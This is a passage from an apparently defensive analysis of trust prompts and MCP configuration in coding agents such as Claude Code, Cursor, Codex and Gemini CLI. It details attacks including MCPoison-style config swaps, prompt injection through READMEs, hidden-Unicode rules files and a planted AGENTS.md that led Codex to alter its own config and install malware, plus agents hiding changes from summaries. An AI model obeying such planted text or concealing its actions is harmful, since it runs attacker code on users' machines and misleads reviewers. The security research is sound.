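| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes |
| Cursor's terminal agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI's prompt gives users the most information because it lists the names of the servers a project would start. A developer who expected a documentation project and saw three servers listed would have a reason to stop. However, the project's author chooses the names. Adversa AI points out that an attacker would pick something ordinary, such as `linter`, and in that case the list could reassure the user. The command that starts each server would be more informative. Folder trust is off by default in Gemini CLI, so a user who has never turned it on would presumably not see this prompt.

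Cursor's terminal agent asks about the folder and warns about MCP, which is surprising because the company's editor ships with Workspace Trust off. In its recommendations, Adversa AI praises Cursor for coming close to a separate MCP question that defaults to no, but in its own comparison it records the default as "Trust". The comparison is more likely to be right because it describes what appeared on the screen.

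The comparison comes from one company and gives a version number only for Claude Code, so later releases of the other products may behave differently. It also lacks the other vendors' accounts. Adversa AI did not report the behaviour to them as a vulnerability because it considered it a convention shared by all four products. Its chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, told Help Net Security (*One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*) that VS Code's agent mode behaves the same way but shows a different message. This is consistent with Microsoft's rule that a project's servers inherit workspace trust.

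### Which settings a project may use

Adversa AI's complaint about the prompt is stronger because Anthropic already stops projects from using some settings. In May 2026, for example, a project could not set `autoMode`, which Adversa AI says automatically approves the agent's built-in tools. But the project could approve its own servers, which Adversa AI considers more dangerous.

*TrustFall* contradicts itself about `bypassPermissions`. One table shows that a project can set this mode, but that Claude Code then displays a second warning in red, with "No, exit" already selected. According to another table, Anthropic blocked projects from setting the mode in version 2.1.53. Anthropic's documentation shows that `bypassPermissions` took effect from any settings file until version 2.1.257, so the table with the red warning was right about version 2.1.129. The change in 2.1.53 only stopped the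 setting from suppressing the trust prompt.

Anthropic made the later change after *TrustFall* appeared. Anthropic's *Week 26 · June 22–26, 2026* (2026) places versions 2.1.185 to 2.1.193 in late June, so 2.1.257 came out after that. The table compares the position in May with the current documentation.

| Setting in the project's file | What it does | In May 2026 | In the current documentation |
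| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `permissions.defaultMode` set to `bypassPermissions` | Skips permission prompts | Worked if the user accepted a separate red warning | Has no effect |
| `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt` | Skips the red warning | Had no effect | Counts in the user's or the organisation's settings |
| `enableAllProjectMcpServers` | Approves all the project's servers | Worked after the trust prompt | Has no effect until the user trusts the folder |
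| `enabledMcpjsonServers` | Approves the servers it names | Worked after the trust prompt | Has no effect until the user trusts the folder |
| `permissions.allow` | Lets the model use listed tools without asking | Worked after the trust prompt | Has no effect until the user trusts the folder, and the prompt lists the rules |

The difference that Adversa AI criticised has therefore grown. A project can no longer switch off the agent's permission prompts, even if the user trusts it, but it can apparently still approve its own servers.

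### What has changed since

Anthropic's documentation now describes a trust prompt that lists the project's allow rules and the additional directories the agent could access, before the user accepts. Adversa AI saw no such list in version 2.1.129, so Anthropic probably added it later, although the list could also have been missing because the test project had no allow rules. The list partly addresses the complaint about `permissions.allow`, since users can now see that a project would pre-approve a tool.

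The documentation for the startup trust prompt mentions only rules and directories. Claude Code shows a second trust prompt when a user moves a running session to an unfamiliar folder with the `/cd` command. Since version 2.1.246, this second prompt has also listed the hooks and helper commands that the folder's settings would activate. A developer who enters a project with `/cd` can therefore learn more about it than one who starts Claude Code there. The `/cd` prompt also shows that Claude Code can collect this information before the user trusts the project.

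Neither description mentions MCP servers, which have their own approval prompt. Anthropic states that a cloned repository cannot approve its own servers, but then limits this to folders the user has not trusted. In those folders, Claude Code ignores a committed approval and leaves the server marked "Pending approval". This implies that the approval takes effect once the user accepts the trust prompt, as *TrustFall* describes. The same page lists the sessions in which Claude Code skips the server approval prompt, such as those a script starts. The list omits ordinary sessions in trusted projects that have approved their own servers, so even a careful reader could expect a prompt that never appears.

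A developer can use the harmless `project-notes` server to check whether her version of Claude Code lets a project approve its own server. She puts it in a new folder with the `.claude/settings.json` shown above, starts `claude` and accepts the trust prompt. If `started.txt` appears before Claude Code asks about the server, the self-approval worked.

Anthropic has closed a related gap involving the personal file `.claude/settings.local.json`. Until version 2.1.207, Claude Code applied server approvals from this file in folders the user had never trusted, provided Git was not tracking it, even if the file had come from an unpacked archive. The documentation discusses this in connection with `claude mcp list`, which shows the configured servers and connects to the approved ones to check that they work. Connecting to a local server starts it, so a user who ran the command to find out what an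 unpacked project contained could have started a server supplied by the archive's sender.

### Does a yes cover everything in the project?

Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report as outside its threat model. Its reasons are public only in Adversa AI's account of them, because Anthropic did not answer Help Net Security's request for comment before publication. They are consistent with Anthropic's documentation, which makes most of a project's powers depend on the trust prompt. The argument has three steps:

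1. Claude Code shows the trust prompt before the project's configuration takes effect.
2. By answering yes, the user consents to the whole of that configuration, including `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json`.
3. A server that starts afterwards therefore starts with her consent, even if the project supplied the approval for it.

The opening premise is a factual claim that anyone can test. CVE-2025-59536, the two cases in which no prompt appeared, and the API key leak described earlier all violated it, and Anthropic fixed them as vulnerabilities. The case in *TrustFall* does not violate it, because the server waits for the user.

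The argument then depends on the second premise, which could be either a rule or a description of what users mean. If it is a rule, it sets the point at which responsibility passes from Anthropic to the user. A good practical argument for such a rule is that a trusted project can run hooks without further approval, so a hostile author who could not approve a server would write a hook instead. Adversa AI wants Anthropic to stop projects from setting `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, `enabledMcpjsonServers` and `permissions.allow`, but it does not mention hooks. Blocking only those three settings would make an attacker use a different file but would not protect the user.

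If the premise is meant to describe what users mean, it needs evidence that people who answer yes know they are allowing programs to start. Anthropic could cite the words "execute files" in the prompt and the similar questions editors have asked since 2021. But Claude Code's own design makes the premise harder to defend. It now ignores a project's request for `bypassPermissions` even after a yes, so Anthropic doesn't treat the answer as consent to every setting in the file. Claude Code also has a separate prompt for MCP servers, which would have little purpose if trusting the folder already approved those servers.

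When Adversa AI pressed Anthropic on this inconsistency, Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different surfaces. In its view, the red warning was an extra layer of defence on one surface, and its absence elsewhere did not mean a boundary was missing. Adversa AI finds this unconvincing because a self-approved server runs immediately, without any decision by the model, whereas `bypassPermissions` only removes the checks on what the model decides to do.

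The difference has a better defence than the one Adversa AI reports. An agent that skips permission prompts may also act on hostile text in a web page or a bug report, so `bypassPermissions` exposes the user to people other than the project's author. A server that the project approves for itself exposes her mainly to the author, whom she has just said she trusts. Anthropic could therefore have a reason to guard `bypassPermissions` more closely, even if self-approval is the more direct danger. But this defence also assumes that when she said she trusted the author, she meant to let the author start programs on her machine.

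That assumption is what Adversa AI denies. It accepts that Anthropic may decide where the boundary lies and that *TrustFall* does not cross it. Its own argument is about the quality of the consent:

1. A yes counts as informed consent only if the user could tell what it would permit.
2. The prompt in version 2.1 does not disclose that programs from the project will start, which ones they are, or that they can reach files outside the folder.
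3. A reasonable user takes trusting a folder to mean trusting the code inside it, and does not expect programs to start without another question.

Few people would dispute the principle in the first step. Anthropic could argue that it is irrelevant, because a rule about responsibility can work without informed consent, much as a licence agreement binds people who have not read it. Anthropic would then have to stop describing a user's yes to the prompt as consent to the full configuration, and defend the rule on practical grounds alone.

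The description of the prompt is largely correct for version 2.1.129, but the prompt did mention executing files, so the user had some notice that trusting the folder could lead to running code. She had no warning that the code would run immediately, and the word "here" drew her attention away from the danger to her other files.

Adversa AI presents no survey or experiment to show what a reasonable user understands from the prompt. Microsoft's user studies in 2021 showed that developers can badly misread a trust feature, but those studies tested different software. Researchers could settle the question with a small study in which they show developers the prompt, ask what they expect to happen after a yes, and compare the answers with those of a group who saw the pre-2.1 wording.

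Such a study might also weaken Adversa AI's case for restoring the warning. Adversa AI observes that developers click through trust prompts dozens of times a week, and if they don't read the prompt, a longer one will not inform them. Its proposal to make "no" the default answer is better suited to people who press Enter out of habit. The separate option to continue without MCP servers would help those who do read.

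The strongest support for Adversa AI's position is an August 2025 Anthropic advisory that Adversa AI omits from its list of Anthropic's earlier patches. Anthropic issued it because a prompt did not make clear what the user was allowing by accepting. As in *TrustFall*, the project's commands ran after the user accepted. If accepting always covered the whole configuration, the hook finding would not have been a vulnerability either. Anthropic could reply that the old prompt contained a misleading promise about permission, while the current one is merely short. That difference is real, but the GitLab copy of the advisory does not mention the promise. It describes the flaw as the prompt's failure to explain that files could run without additional confirmation, which the prompt in version 2.1.129 did not explain either.

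Anthropic is therefore right that *TrustFall* does not bypass its trust prompt, and Adversa AI has the better case that the prompt gave too little information for an informed answer. How much a vendor should tell users at the boundary it has chosen is a product decision, and Anthropic has begun to tell them more by listing allow rules and directories. Listing each server with its command would also show users the programs that start first. The list would still describe only the configuration present when the user answers, and Anthropic's premise does not specify whether consent to "the full project configuration" includes a server that someone adds the following week.

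## Changes to a project after it has been trusted

Anthropic has since said that trust in a folder covers the repository's configuration and anything the user later checks out there, including other branches. *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), a post by the cybersecurity training company Immersive Labs, quotes the reply to a bug report in which Anthropic said this.

Under this rule the agent asks once, and every later session relies on that answer, even if other people have since changed the files. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap, in which a program checks something and later uses it without checking again. Mindgard applies the term to coding agents, where the check is the user's answer to the trust prompt, the use is the agent starting a program, and the gap lasts for every session after the first.

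### What a saved answer records

Path-bound trust records only a location. Claude Code saves trust under the path of the repository's top folder. According to Anthropic, this covers the whole repository and its worktrees, but not another Git repository nested inside it. A stranger's repository cloned inside a trusted project therefore triggers its own prompt in Claude Code, but not in VS Code. However, a developer could delete the trusted project, clone a different one to the same path and presumably see no prompt. Mistral's coding agent Vibe lists the configuration files it has detected when it asks for trust, but then saves only a list of folders.

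Content-bound approval applies only to the exact content that was approved and lapses when that content changes. The program usually stores a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so the program can detect a change without keeping a copy of the file.

The terminal tool direnv has worked this way since before coding agents existed. It loads environment variables from a project file named `.envrc` when a developer enters the folder. The file is a shell script, so loading it means running it. direnv does not load a new `.envrc` until the developer types `direnv allow`, which saves a hash of the file's path and contents. If a colleague edits the file, the hash no longer matches, and direnv blocks the file until the developer approves the new version. direnv is a close precedent for coding agents because both run a project's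 code when someone starts work in a folder, although direnv normally has only one short file to check.

### MCPoison: an approved name with a new command

Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server, but it remembered only the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, a report from Check Point, called the resulting flaw MCPoison. The attack takes four steps:

1. Someone with write access to a shared repository commits an MCP entry with a harmless command, such as `echo`, which only prints text.
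2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees the approval prompt and accepts.
3. The attacker changes the command and leaves the name alone.
4. The colleague pulls the change or reopens Cursor, which starts the new command without asking.

Cursor processed the entry, and so ran the new command, every time the project opened. In Check Point's demonstration, each launch gave control of the colleague's computer to a remote machine. The entry was harmless at the time of approval, so examining the server carefully beforehand would not have helped.

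MITRE's CVE record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected, with a severity score of 7.2. The attacker needs either a way to write files on the victim's machine or write access to a branch she uses in a repository with an MCP server she has already approved. As of 4 August 2025, CISA had recorded no known exploitation.

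Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 thirteen days later. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to a server's configuration, even an added space. This prevents an attacker from disguising a change, but a colleague who only reformats the file will also trigger a prompt. Check Point's report places the file at `.cursor/rules/mcp.json`, while Cursor's usual location is `.cursor/mcp.json`, so anyone checking a repository should look in both.

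### The same gap in three other agents

Within two weeks in February 2026, Mindgard reported similar behaviour to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each case, a user trusted a project whose configuration was harmless, and a later commit changed that configuration. When the user next opened Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent started the command in the new configuration without asking. Mindgard found nine further ways to exploit this behaviour in Claude Code, all through files that Git tracks. Some ran commands, while others leaked data or fed instructions to the model.

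All three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic marked its report "Informative", OpenAI "Informational" with priority P5, and Google "Won't Fix" because the behaviour was intended. Mindgard points out that Codex already calculates a fingerprint of the project's configuration, so OpenAI would only need to withdraw trust when the fingerprint changes. Gemini CLI can list a project's servers in its first trust prompt, but it does not show the prompt again when those servers change.

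In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt traced the cause in Claude Code's program files. The approval prompt shows a server's command and arguments, but not its environment variables or web address. If the user accepts, Claude Code saves only the server's name, in the `enabledMcpjsonServers` list of `.claude/settings.local.json`.

In the next session, Claude Code compares names, treating punctuation marks as interchangeable, and starts whatever command the entry now contains. Belt confirmed this in version 2.1.63 by approving a server and then pointing its entry at a different script. Anthropic closed this report as "Informative" too, arguing that someone who can change a project's `.mcp.json` already has significant trust within the project. The CVE record for Cursor describes an attacker in the same position but rates the flaw as high severity.

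| Agent | What it compares with the saved answer | After a colleague changes an approved server's command |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cursor before 1.3 | The server's name | Starts the new command |
| Cursor 1.3 | The server's configuration | Asks again |
| Claude Code 2.1.63 | The folder's path and the server's name | Starts the new command |
| Codex, February 2026 | The project's path | Starts the new command |
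| Gemini CLI, February 2026 | The folder's path | Starts the new command |

Mindgard treats Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI as repeats of MCPoison, the Cursor vulnerability, but the comparison fits Claude Code best. Cursor and Claude Code each showed the user a particular command, got her approval and later ran a different one. Codex and Gemini CLI asked only about the folder, so she had never approved a specific command. Anthropic's *Connect to MCP servers* says the server prompt is meant to stop a cloned repository from starting processes without the user's consent. Keeping an approval after the command changes defeats that purpose, so Anthropic's position is the hardest of the three to defend.

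According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks for approval the first time it encounters a project's server. A developer can test whether a recent version also asks after the server changes. She approves `project-notes` individually, rather than approving all servers, and ends the session. She then copies the server's script to `tools/notes_copy.py`, edits the copy so that it writes to `changed.txt`, and puts the new file name in `args`. If `changed.txt` appears the next time she starts `claude`, without a new request for approval, the approval still depends on the server's name. She can clear her saved answers with `claude mcp reset-project-choices`, which Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* describes.

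### A pull request on the maintainer's laptop

In the earlier cases the attacker needed write access or an accepted change, but Immersive Labs described an attack that needs neither. For example, the maintainer of an open-source project trusted her own repository months ago, and a stranger now opens a pull request that fixes a known bug. When she switches to the stranger's branch and opens Claude Code for help with the review, a program from the branch starts before she types anything.

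Immersive Labs tested this with a copy of Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building websites. The test branch added an `.mcp.json` that defined a server named `playwright`, a name that would not stand out in a JavaScript project. Starting Claude Code on that branch gave a remote machine control of the computer, even when the user had not signed in to an Anthropic account. Anthropic replied that signing in is not a security boundary for local servers.

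Accounts differ on whether the server needed its own approval. Immersive Labs writes that no approval prompt appeared. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code asks before using a project's servers in an interactive session, and its security page lists this approval separately from the trust dialog. Belt's tests support the documentation, since a server with a new name triggered a prompt unless the user had already approved all servers.

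The post does not give the version of Claude Code or list the approvals already saved on the test machine. Several things could explain the missing question:

- The tester may have approved all of the project's servers in an earlier session.
- The branch may have approved its own server in `.claude/settings.json`, which works in a trusted folder. Anthropic's reply mentions this file, but Immersive Labs describes `.mcp.json` as the only suspicious addition.
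- The session may have been of a kind that skips the question, such as one in `bypassPermissions` mode with the warning turned off.

Most likely, a new server needs approval in an ordinary session, and some existing approval covered this one. The post is therefore weak evidence that Claude Code starts any new server without asking. Anthropic's reply confirms that trust in a folder extends to a stranger's branch, so the post is strong evidence for that.

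The separate question would not have protected the maintainer for long. If her project already has MCP servers, their names are public, and a stranger could reuse a name she has probably approved. The branch could also contain a hook, which needs no separate approval in a trusted folder.

Immersive Labs advises reviewing these files before switching branches. On GitHub, a maintainer can do this with two commands, replacing `123` with the number of the pull request:

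```
git fetch origin pull/123/head
git diff HEAD...FETCH_HEAD -- .mcp.json .claude .codex .gemini .cursor .vscode
```

The first command downloads the proposed commits without changing the files in her working folder. The second shows what those commits would change in the listed files and folders at the top level of the project.

### How a hash would make an approval lapse

Mindgard and Immersive Labs propose much the same remedy. With the `project-notes` server it would work like this:

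1. The developer accepts the trust prompt. The agent calculates a hash of `.mcp.json`, of the other configuration files that can start programs, and of the files they refer to, here `tools/notes_server.py`.
2. The agent saves the hashes with its record of trust. The record has to be outside the repository, so that a commit can't change it.
3. At the start of the next session, before it starts any server, the agent calculates the hashes again. If they match, it carries on without a question.
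4. A colleague then commits an entry that runs a different script. The hash of `.mcp.json` no longer matches, so the agent pauses and shows the old line, the new line and the name of the person who committed the change.
5. If the developer accepts, the agent saves the new hash. If she refuses, it does not start the server.

The name in step 4 is only a clue, because Git lets people commit under any name. The agent also has to start the server from the same copy of the file that it hashed. If it read the file again, the content could have changed in between, which would recreate the original gap on a smaller scale.

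Belt would hash each server's entry separately, including its environment variables and address, so that a change to one server would not affect the approval of the others. Hashing the whole file causes more approval prompts, but it also detects changes to fields that the vendor did not think to include in the per-server hashes.

Vendors would also have to decide how many approved versions of a configuration an agent should store. An agent that stored only the latest one would prompt for approval again every time a developer moved between two branches with different configurations. direnv keeps earlier approvals, so a developer can return to an approved version without approving it again, but an old version with a known flaw also stays approved.

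Immersive Labs concedes that an attacker with access to the machine could change the stored hashes. This is a minor weakness, because such an attacker could usually edit the user's own configuration and start programs that way.

### What the hash does not cover

A hash detects changes only in the files that the agent includes. `notes_server.py` might load a second script, `tools/search.py`, which might load others. Under Mindgard's proposal, the agent would follow references from the configuration to other files. It could do this reliably for a script that an entry names, but not for everything the script loads, because a program can decide what to load while it runs. direnv likewise does not check a file that an approved `.envrc` loads with `source_env`. To be certain, the agent would have to hash the whole project, and the approval would then lapse at almost every pull.

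Some of the code may not be in the repository. The browser server in Anthropic's guide starts with `npx -y @playwright/mcp@latest`, and this entry stays the same when npm delivers a new release. Belt notes that an attacker who can publish a malicious version of a package does not have to change `.mcp.json`. Pinning an exact version in the entry helps, because an upgrade then changes the entry and triggers a prompt to the user. But the package's dependencies may still change.

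An entry can also download a script from a web address and run it. Immersive Labs points out that whoever controls the address can rewrite the script at any time, or send nothing to security scanners. A developer who approves such an entry in effect approves whatever the address serves in future, even if the entry is hashed.

Whether to hash instruction files is a harder choice. Mindgard includes `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` among the files that can affect an agent, but leaves them out of its list of files to hash. Teams may revise these files often as they learn how to guide the model, and hashing them would trigger a new trust prompt after each revision. Leaving them out lets an attacker change the model's instructions without the user being asked to approve the change, although the text can't start a program by itself.

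### Counting prompts under three rules

The number of prompts a developer would see depends on how often the files change. Mindgard writes that MCP entries and hooks rarely change once a project is set up, and expects no prompts in an ordinary week. It gives no figures, and no published study seems to have counted such changes across real projects.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer works 220 days a year in five repositories and pulls new commits in each on 100 of those days. In each repository, the files that can start programs change 4 times a year, the scripts those files refer to change 10 times, and the instruction files change 24 times. Each change arrives in a separate pull.

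| Rule | Calculation | Prompts in the first year |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Path-bound trust | 5 | 5 |
| Content-bound, configuration files only | 5 + 5 × 4 | 25 |
| Content-bound, with the scripts they refer to | 5 + 5 × (4 + 10) | 75 |
| Content-bound, with scripts and instruction files | 5 + 5 × (4 + 10 + 24) | 195 |
| A question after every pull | 5 + 5 × 100 | 505 |

If only changes to configuration files trigger a prompt, the developer sees one about every nine working days. Including the scripts raises that to about one every three days, and adding the instruction files raises it to nearly one a day. Prompting after every pull would produce more than two a day, almost all about changes that can't start anything when the agent opens.

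The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If the configuration files changed every week instead of four times a year, even the narrowest content-bound rule would produce 265 prompts, more than one per working day. A team can replace the invented number with its own by running this command in a repository:

```
git log --oneline --since="1 year ago" -- .mcp.json .claude/settings.json .codex .gemini/settings.json
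```

Each line of the output is one commit that changed at least one of these files. The count may be too high, because it includes the developer's own commits and one pull can bring in several commits. It may also be too low for Codex, which reads configuration from subfolders that this command does not search.

### Does trust in a repository include its future?

Taken together, the vendors' replies make this argument:

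1. A user who trusts a repository also trusts what arrives in it later.
2. Pull requests and code review keep harmful changes out.
3. Asking again after each change would tire users, who would stop reading the prompts.
4. The agent should therefore ask about a folder once and leave later changes to the team.

Google relied on the claim about later content. Anthropic added the claim about code review, and OpenAI the one about tired users.

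Mindgard objects that a repository's contributors change over time. If a user trusts a repository in January, her answer also covers commits by a contractor who joins in July and by a thief who steals a colleague's access token in March. She cannot limit her trust to certain contributors or to commits before a certain date. The prompt also does not tell her that her answer covers future commits, which raises the problem of informed consent again.

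The vendors have a better defence than the replies that Mindgard and Immersive Labs report. A developer who pulls her colleagues' work usually then builds it, and nobody expects the build tool to ask about a changed build script. Asking her about a changed `.mcp.json` would block only one of the many ways a malicious change could run code on her machine. This defence does not apply to the maintainer in Immersive Labs' example, who wanted to read a stranger's code before deciding whether to run it.

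Both sides cite VS Code as a precedent. Anthropic says that Workspace Trust does not prompt the user again after a pull or a branch switch, and Immersive Labs agrees. Mindgard quotes a VS Code page that says users must confirm a workspace's MCP server again after its configuration changes. As noted earlier, that page is probably out of date, and under the current rule a project's servers inherit the trust given to the workspace. VS Code therefore now supports Anthropic's side, and Cursor and direnv are better examples for Mindgard. These precedents show that prompting again is practical and that a large vendor has chosen not to do it, but they don't show which design is safer.

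Code review protects a developer who pulls only changes that her colleagues have read and merged. Reviewers are more likely to miss a small change to a configuration file in a large pull request, and an attacker with a stolen token may be able to push to an unprotected branch without any review. Review does not protect a maintainer who switches to a proposed branch to examine it, because the agent has already started the configured program by the time she can reject the change.

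Since the fix that NVD records, Anthropic's GitHub Action has used the base branch's configuration instead of the contributor's, so Anthropic itself does not rely on review to protect build servers. The maintainer trusted the folder on her laptop before the pull request existed, so she had no more opportunity to judge its files than the author of a workflow does. This weakens the argument Anthropic could make for treating the two cases differently, which is that she had trusted her folder and nobody had trusted the one on the build server. Her laptop may also hold more valuable credentials than a temporary build machine.

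OpenAI's concern about prompt fatigue is justified for some versions of the remedy. In the example above, a rule that included instruction files produced almost one prompt a day. OpenAI also warned that several tools might each ask about changes, and Mindgard accepts that this is a real coordination problem. If three agents asked separately, the 25 prompts in the example would become 75. Immersive Labs admits that some users would click through the new prompts too.

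The concern is much weaker if the rule covers only configuration that can start programs. Since July 2025, Cursor has prompted users about every changed MCP entry, and OpenAI already ties its review of Codex hooks to each hook's exact definition. A prompt about one changed line is also easier to answer well than the original prompt about a whole folder, because the developer can see what is different and ask the colleague who changed it.

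A vendor that still finds this too many prompts could start by asking only about unmerged branches. The agent would keep using the configuration from the branch the user had trusted, as Anthropic's action does on a build server, and would ask only when the user wanted to use the pull request's version. A maintainer would see no extra prompts in a year when no pull request changed the configuration files.

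## Instruction files and configuration written by the agent

An agent that asks for approval again whenever an MCP entry changes would probably still accept changes to instruction files without asking. Both an MCP entry and an `AGENTS.md` file can lead to a stranger's script running on the developer's machine. An approved MCP entry starts its program every time, without involving the model, but if `AGENTS.md` recommends the same script, the model may run it, ask about it, ignore it or refuse.

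This limits what a trust prompt can do. If the user declines, the agent can skip the MCP entry, which guarantees that the server does not start. But no agent can guarantee that text its model reads will have no influence, so the only sure way to keep an instruction file from affecting the model is not to load it.

### How project text reaches the model

The AGENTS.md website describes the file as a README for agents and reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. Its sample file lists the commands for installing, running and testing a project, followed by a few style rules. Van der Lee's *How to write an AGENTS.md that coding agents actually follow* (2026) notes that most agents load the file at the start of every session. Codex merges several such files, so instructions from a stranger's repository are combined with the user's own. Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*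 (2026) gives the order as the user's personal file, the one at the project root, and then any in the folders down to the current one.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, published in August 2025, describes how Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, handled a request. VS Code sent the model the user's request along with relevant project files, details about the user and a description of every available tool. If the model answered with a tool call, VS Code ran the tool, added its output to the conversation and sent everything back to the model. VS Code labelled the user's request and the tool's output separately, but the service behind the model combined them into one text. GitHub's tester found that instructions in tool output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time.

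VS Code's Restricted Mode and IBM Bob's safe mode both keep instruction files from the model. OpenAI's documentation is unclear about whether Codex does the same in an untrusted project, but according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), Codex follows instruction files only in trusted folders.

An agent that skips a repository's instruction file can still read malicious instructions in other files. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) describes a July 2026 test by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. They added a note to the README of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. The note recommended a script as a routine security check. When they asked Claude Code and Codex to test the project's security, the agents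 ran the script, which started a hidden program. Both agents were in modes that run a command without the user's approval when a classifier judges it safe. Users had to opt in to those modes, but Claude Code's interactive sessions now start in such a mode by default.

Claude Code shows a trust prompt for any unfamiliar folder, so a user would normally see one even when the attack comes through a README, although The Hacker News writes that this route involves no trust prompt, unlike attacks through `.mcp.json`. However, the README attack needs none of the features that the prompt blocks. The same text worked on four models without changes. In some runs, the newer models detected that the hidden program did not match its supposed source but ran it anyway.

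### Hidden characters in a rules file

Pillar Security, an AI security company, showed in March 2025 that a reviewer could read an instruction file and miss instructions hidden in it. Rules files are Cursor's and Copilot's equivalent of `AGENTS.md`, and developers often copy them from public collections. For *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) wrote a rules file that looked like ordinary advice on HTML but also contained invisible Unicode characters that a model can read as text.

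Karliner then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The page included a script loaded from an outside address, and the agent's reply did not mention it. The hidden text had presented the script as a security requirement and told the model not to mention it. A video shows the same result in Copilot. Karliner does not report the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

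The script in this attack would have run later, in the browsers of people who visited the page, so the attack could succeed without running anything on the developer's machine. A prompt about whether code in a folder may run does not cover that danger, and a sandbox around the agent would not remove it.

Cursor and GitHub both placed the responsibility on users. Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025, and Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the user's. It kept that position two days later after seeing a fuller demonstration. GitHub answered on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users must review and accept what Copilot suggests. That answer is fair for the script, which anyone reading the finished page could see, but poor for the rules file, because Karliner found that the characters were also invisible when a reviewer approved a pull request on GitHub.

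Since 1 May 2025, GitHub's website has shown a warning on any file that contains hidden Unicode text. GitHub (2025) advises opening such a file in an editor that displays the characters, as VS Code does by default. Someone who receives the project as an archive does not see the warning.

Hidden characters may matter less than the demonstration suggests. Johann Rehberger tried them in an attack on Copilot, described in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, and found them unreliable. Models often refused to follow instructions written in them. An attacker can also use visible text if it is dull enough to go unnoticed.

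### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, a company that monitors coding agents, found a 13-kilobyte `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file was aimed at Codex and written like a set of engineering guidelines, and nobody knew how it had got there. Forever's software stopped the customer's agent as it tried to install function-color, a malicious npm package from a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

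Browsers commonly save downloads to that folder without asking, so a website can put a file there without a click. Operating systems make the user approve a downloaded program before it runs, but they do not treat a text file as a program. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), which dates Forever's post to 22 October 2026, describes how its researchers reproduced the attack in a virtual machine:

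1. They visited a test web page, which saved the `AGENTS.md` to the Downloads folder as they left it.
2. They started Codex in that folder and gave it a task.
3. Before it began the task, Codex added a server named "project tools" to its own configuration.
4. Codex installed the package from npm.

The change went into `~/.codex/config.toml`, the user's own configuration file, so later sessions in any folder loaded the attacker's server. Limits on what a project may configure do not help here, for the same reason they did not help with the `CODEX_HOME` flaw.

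Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever report that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened the calculator, and Weizman and Samet ran the real package once. The file's length mattered, because Codex refused a short request to install a package.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a `CLAUDE.md` with instructions to save a small settings change that would send the agent's requests to a server they controlled. The file presented the change as a company's internal gateway. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* identifies the setting as `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which Donenfeld and Vanunu had used to capture API keys. Each redirected request carried the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account. Their server could also pose as the model and send back commands for Claude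 Code to run.

Accounts of the success rate for Claude Code differ. Help Net Security quotes the researchers as saying that Claude changed the settings about 50% of the time, and adds that they got code to run within the same session in about a fifth of tests. Mynavi News gives 50% as the rate for running remote code. Help Net Security's version is more likely to be right because it quotes the researchers directly.

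Neither outlet gives the number of trials, the models or the permission mode. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Codex sessions in that editor ask for approval by default before they use the internet or anything outside the workspace. With the same defaults, both the npm download and the change to `~/.codex/config.toml` should have triggered an approval prompt. Either the researchers used a looser mode, or they approved the steps, or the checks failed, and each would call for a quite different fix. The two percentages also can't be used to rank the products, because the files contained different instructions.

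Forever's data suggests that many people are exposed. About half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 launches of Claude Code there. Forever sells agent monitoring, so its customers may use agents more than most developers do.

### Whether vendors have anything to fix

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. OpenAI took a similar view of an attack that NVIDIA described in April 2026. A compromised Go library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote an `AGENTS.md` with instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave it out of the pull request summary. OpenAI replied that the attack added little to the risk a compromised library already poses.

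OpenAI's reply is reasonable for NVIDIA's example, where the attacker's code was already running on the machine, although the instruction file did let the attacker change the source code and hide the change. The reply does not fit the Downloads case, where a website that could only save a text file got a program to run.

Part of the cause is that trust is tied to a folder's path. Help Net Security explains that once the user has worked in Downloads with Codex, the folder counts as trusted, and any website can then add a file to it. A vendor could change that without changing how agents treat instructions. Claude Code already limits trust in the home directory to one session, and the same rule would suit Downloads. An agent could also ask the user when an instruction file first appears in a folder that had none. New instruction files are much rarer than edits to existing ones, so this would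 avoid most of the prompts that make hashing these files burdensome.

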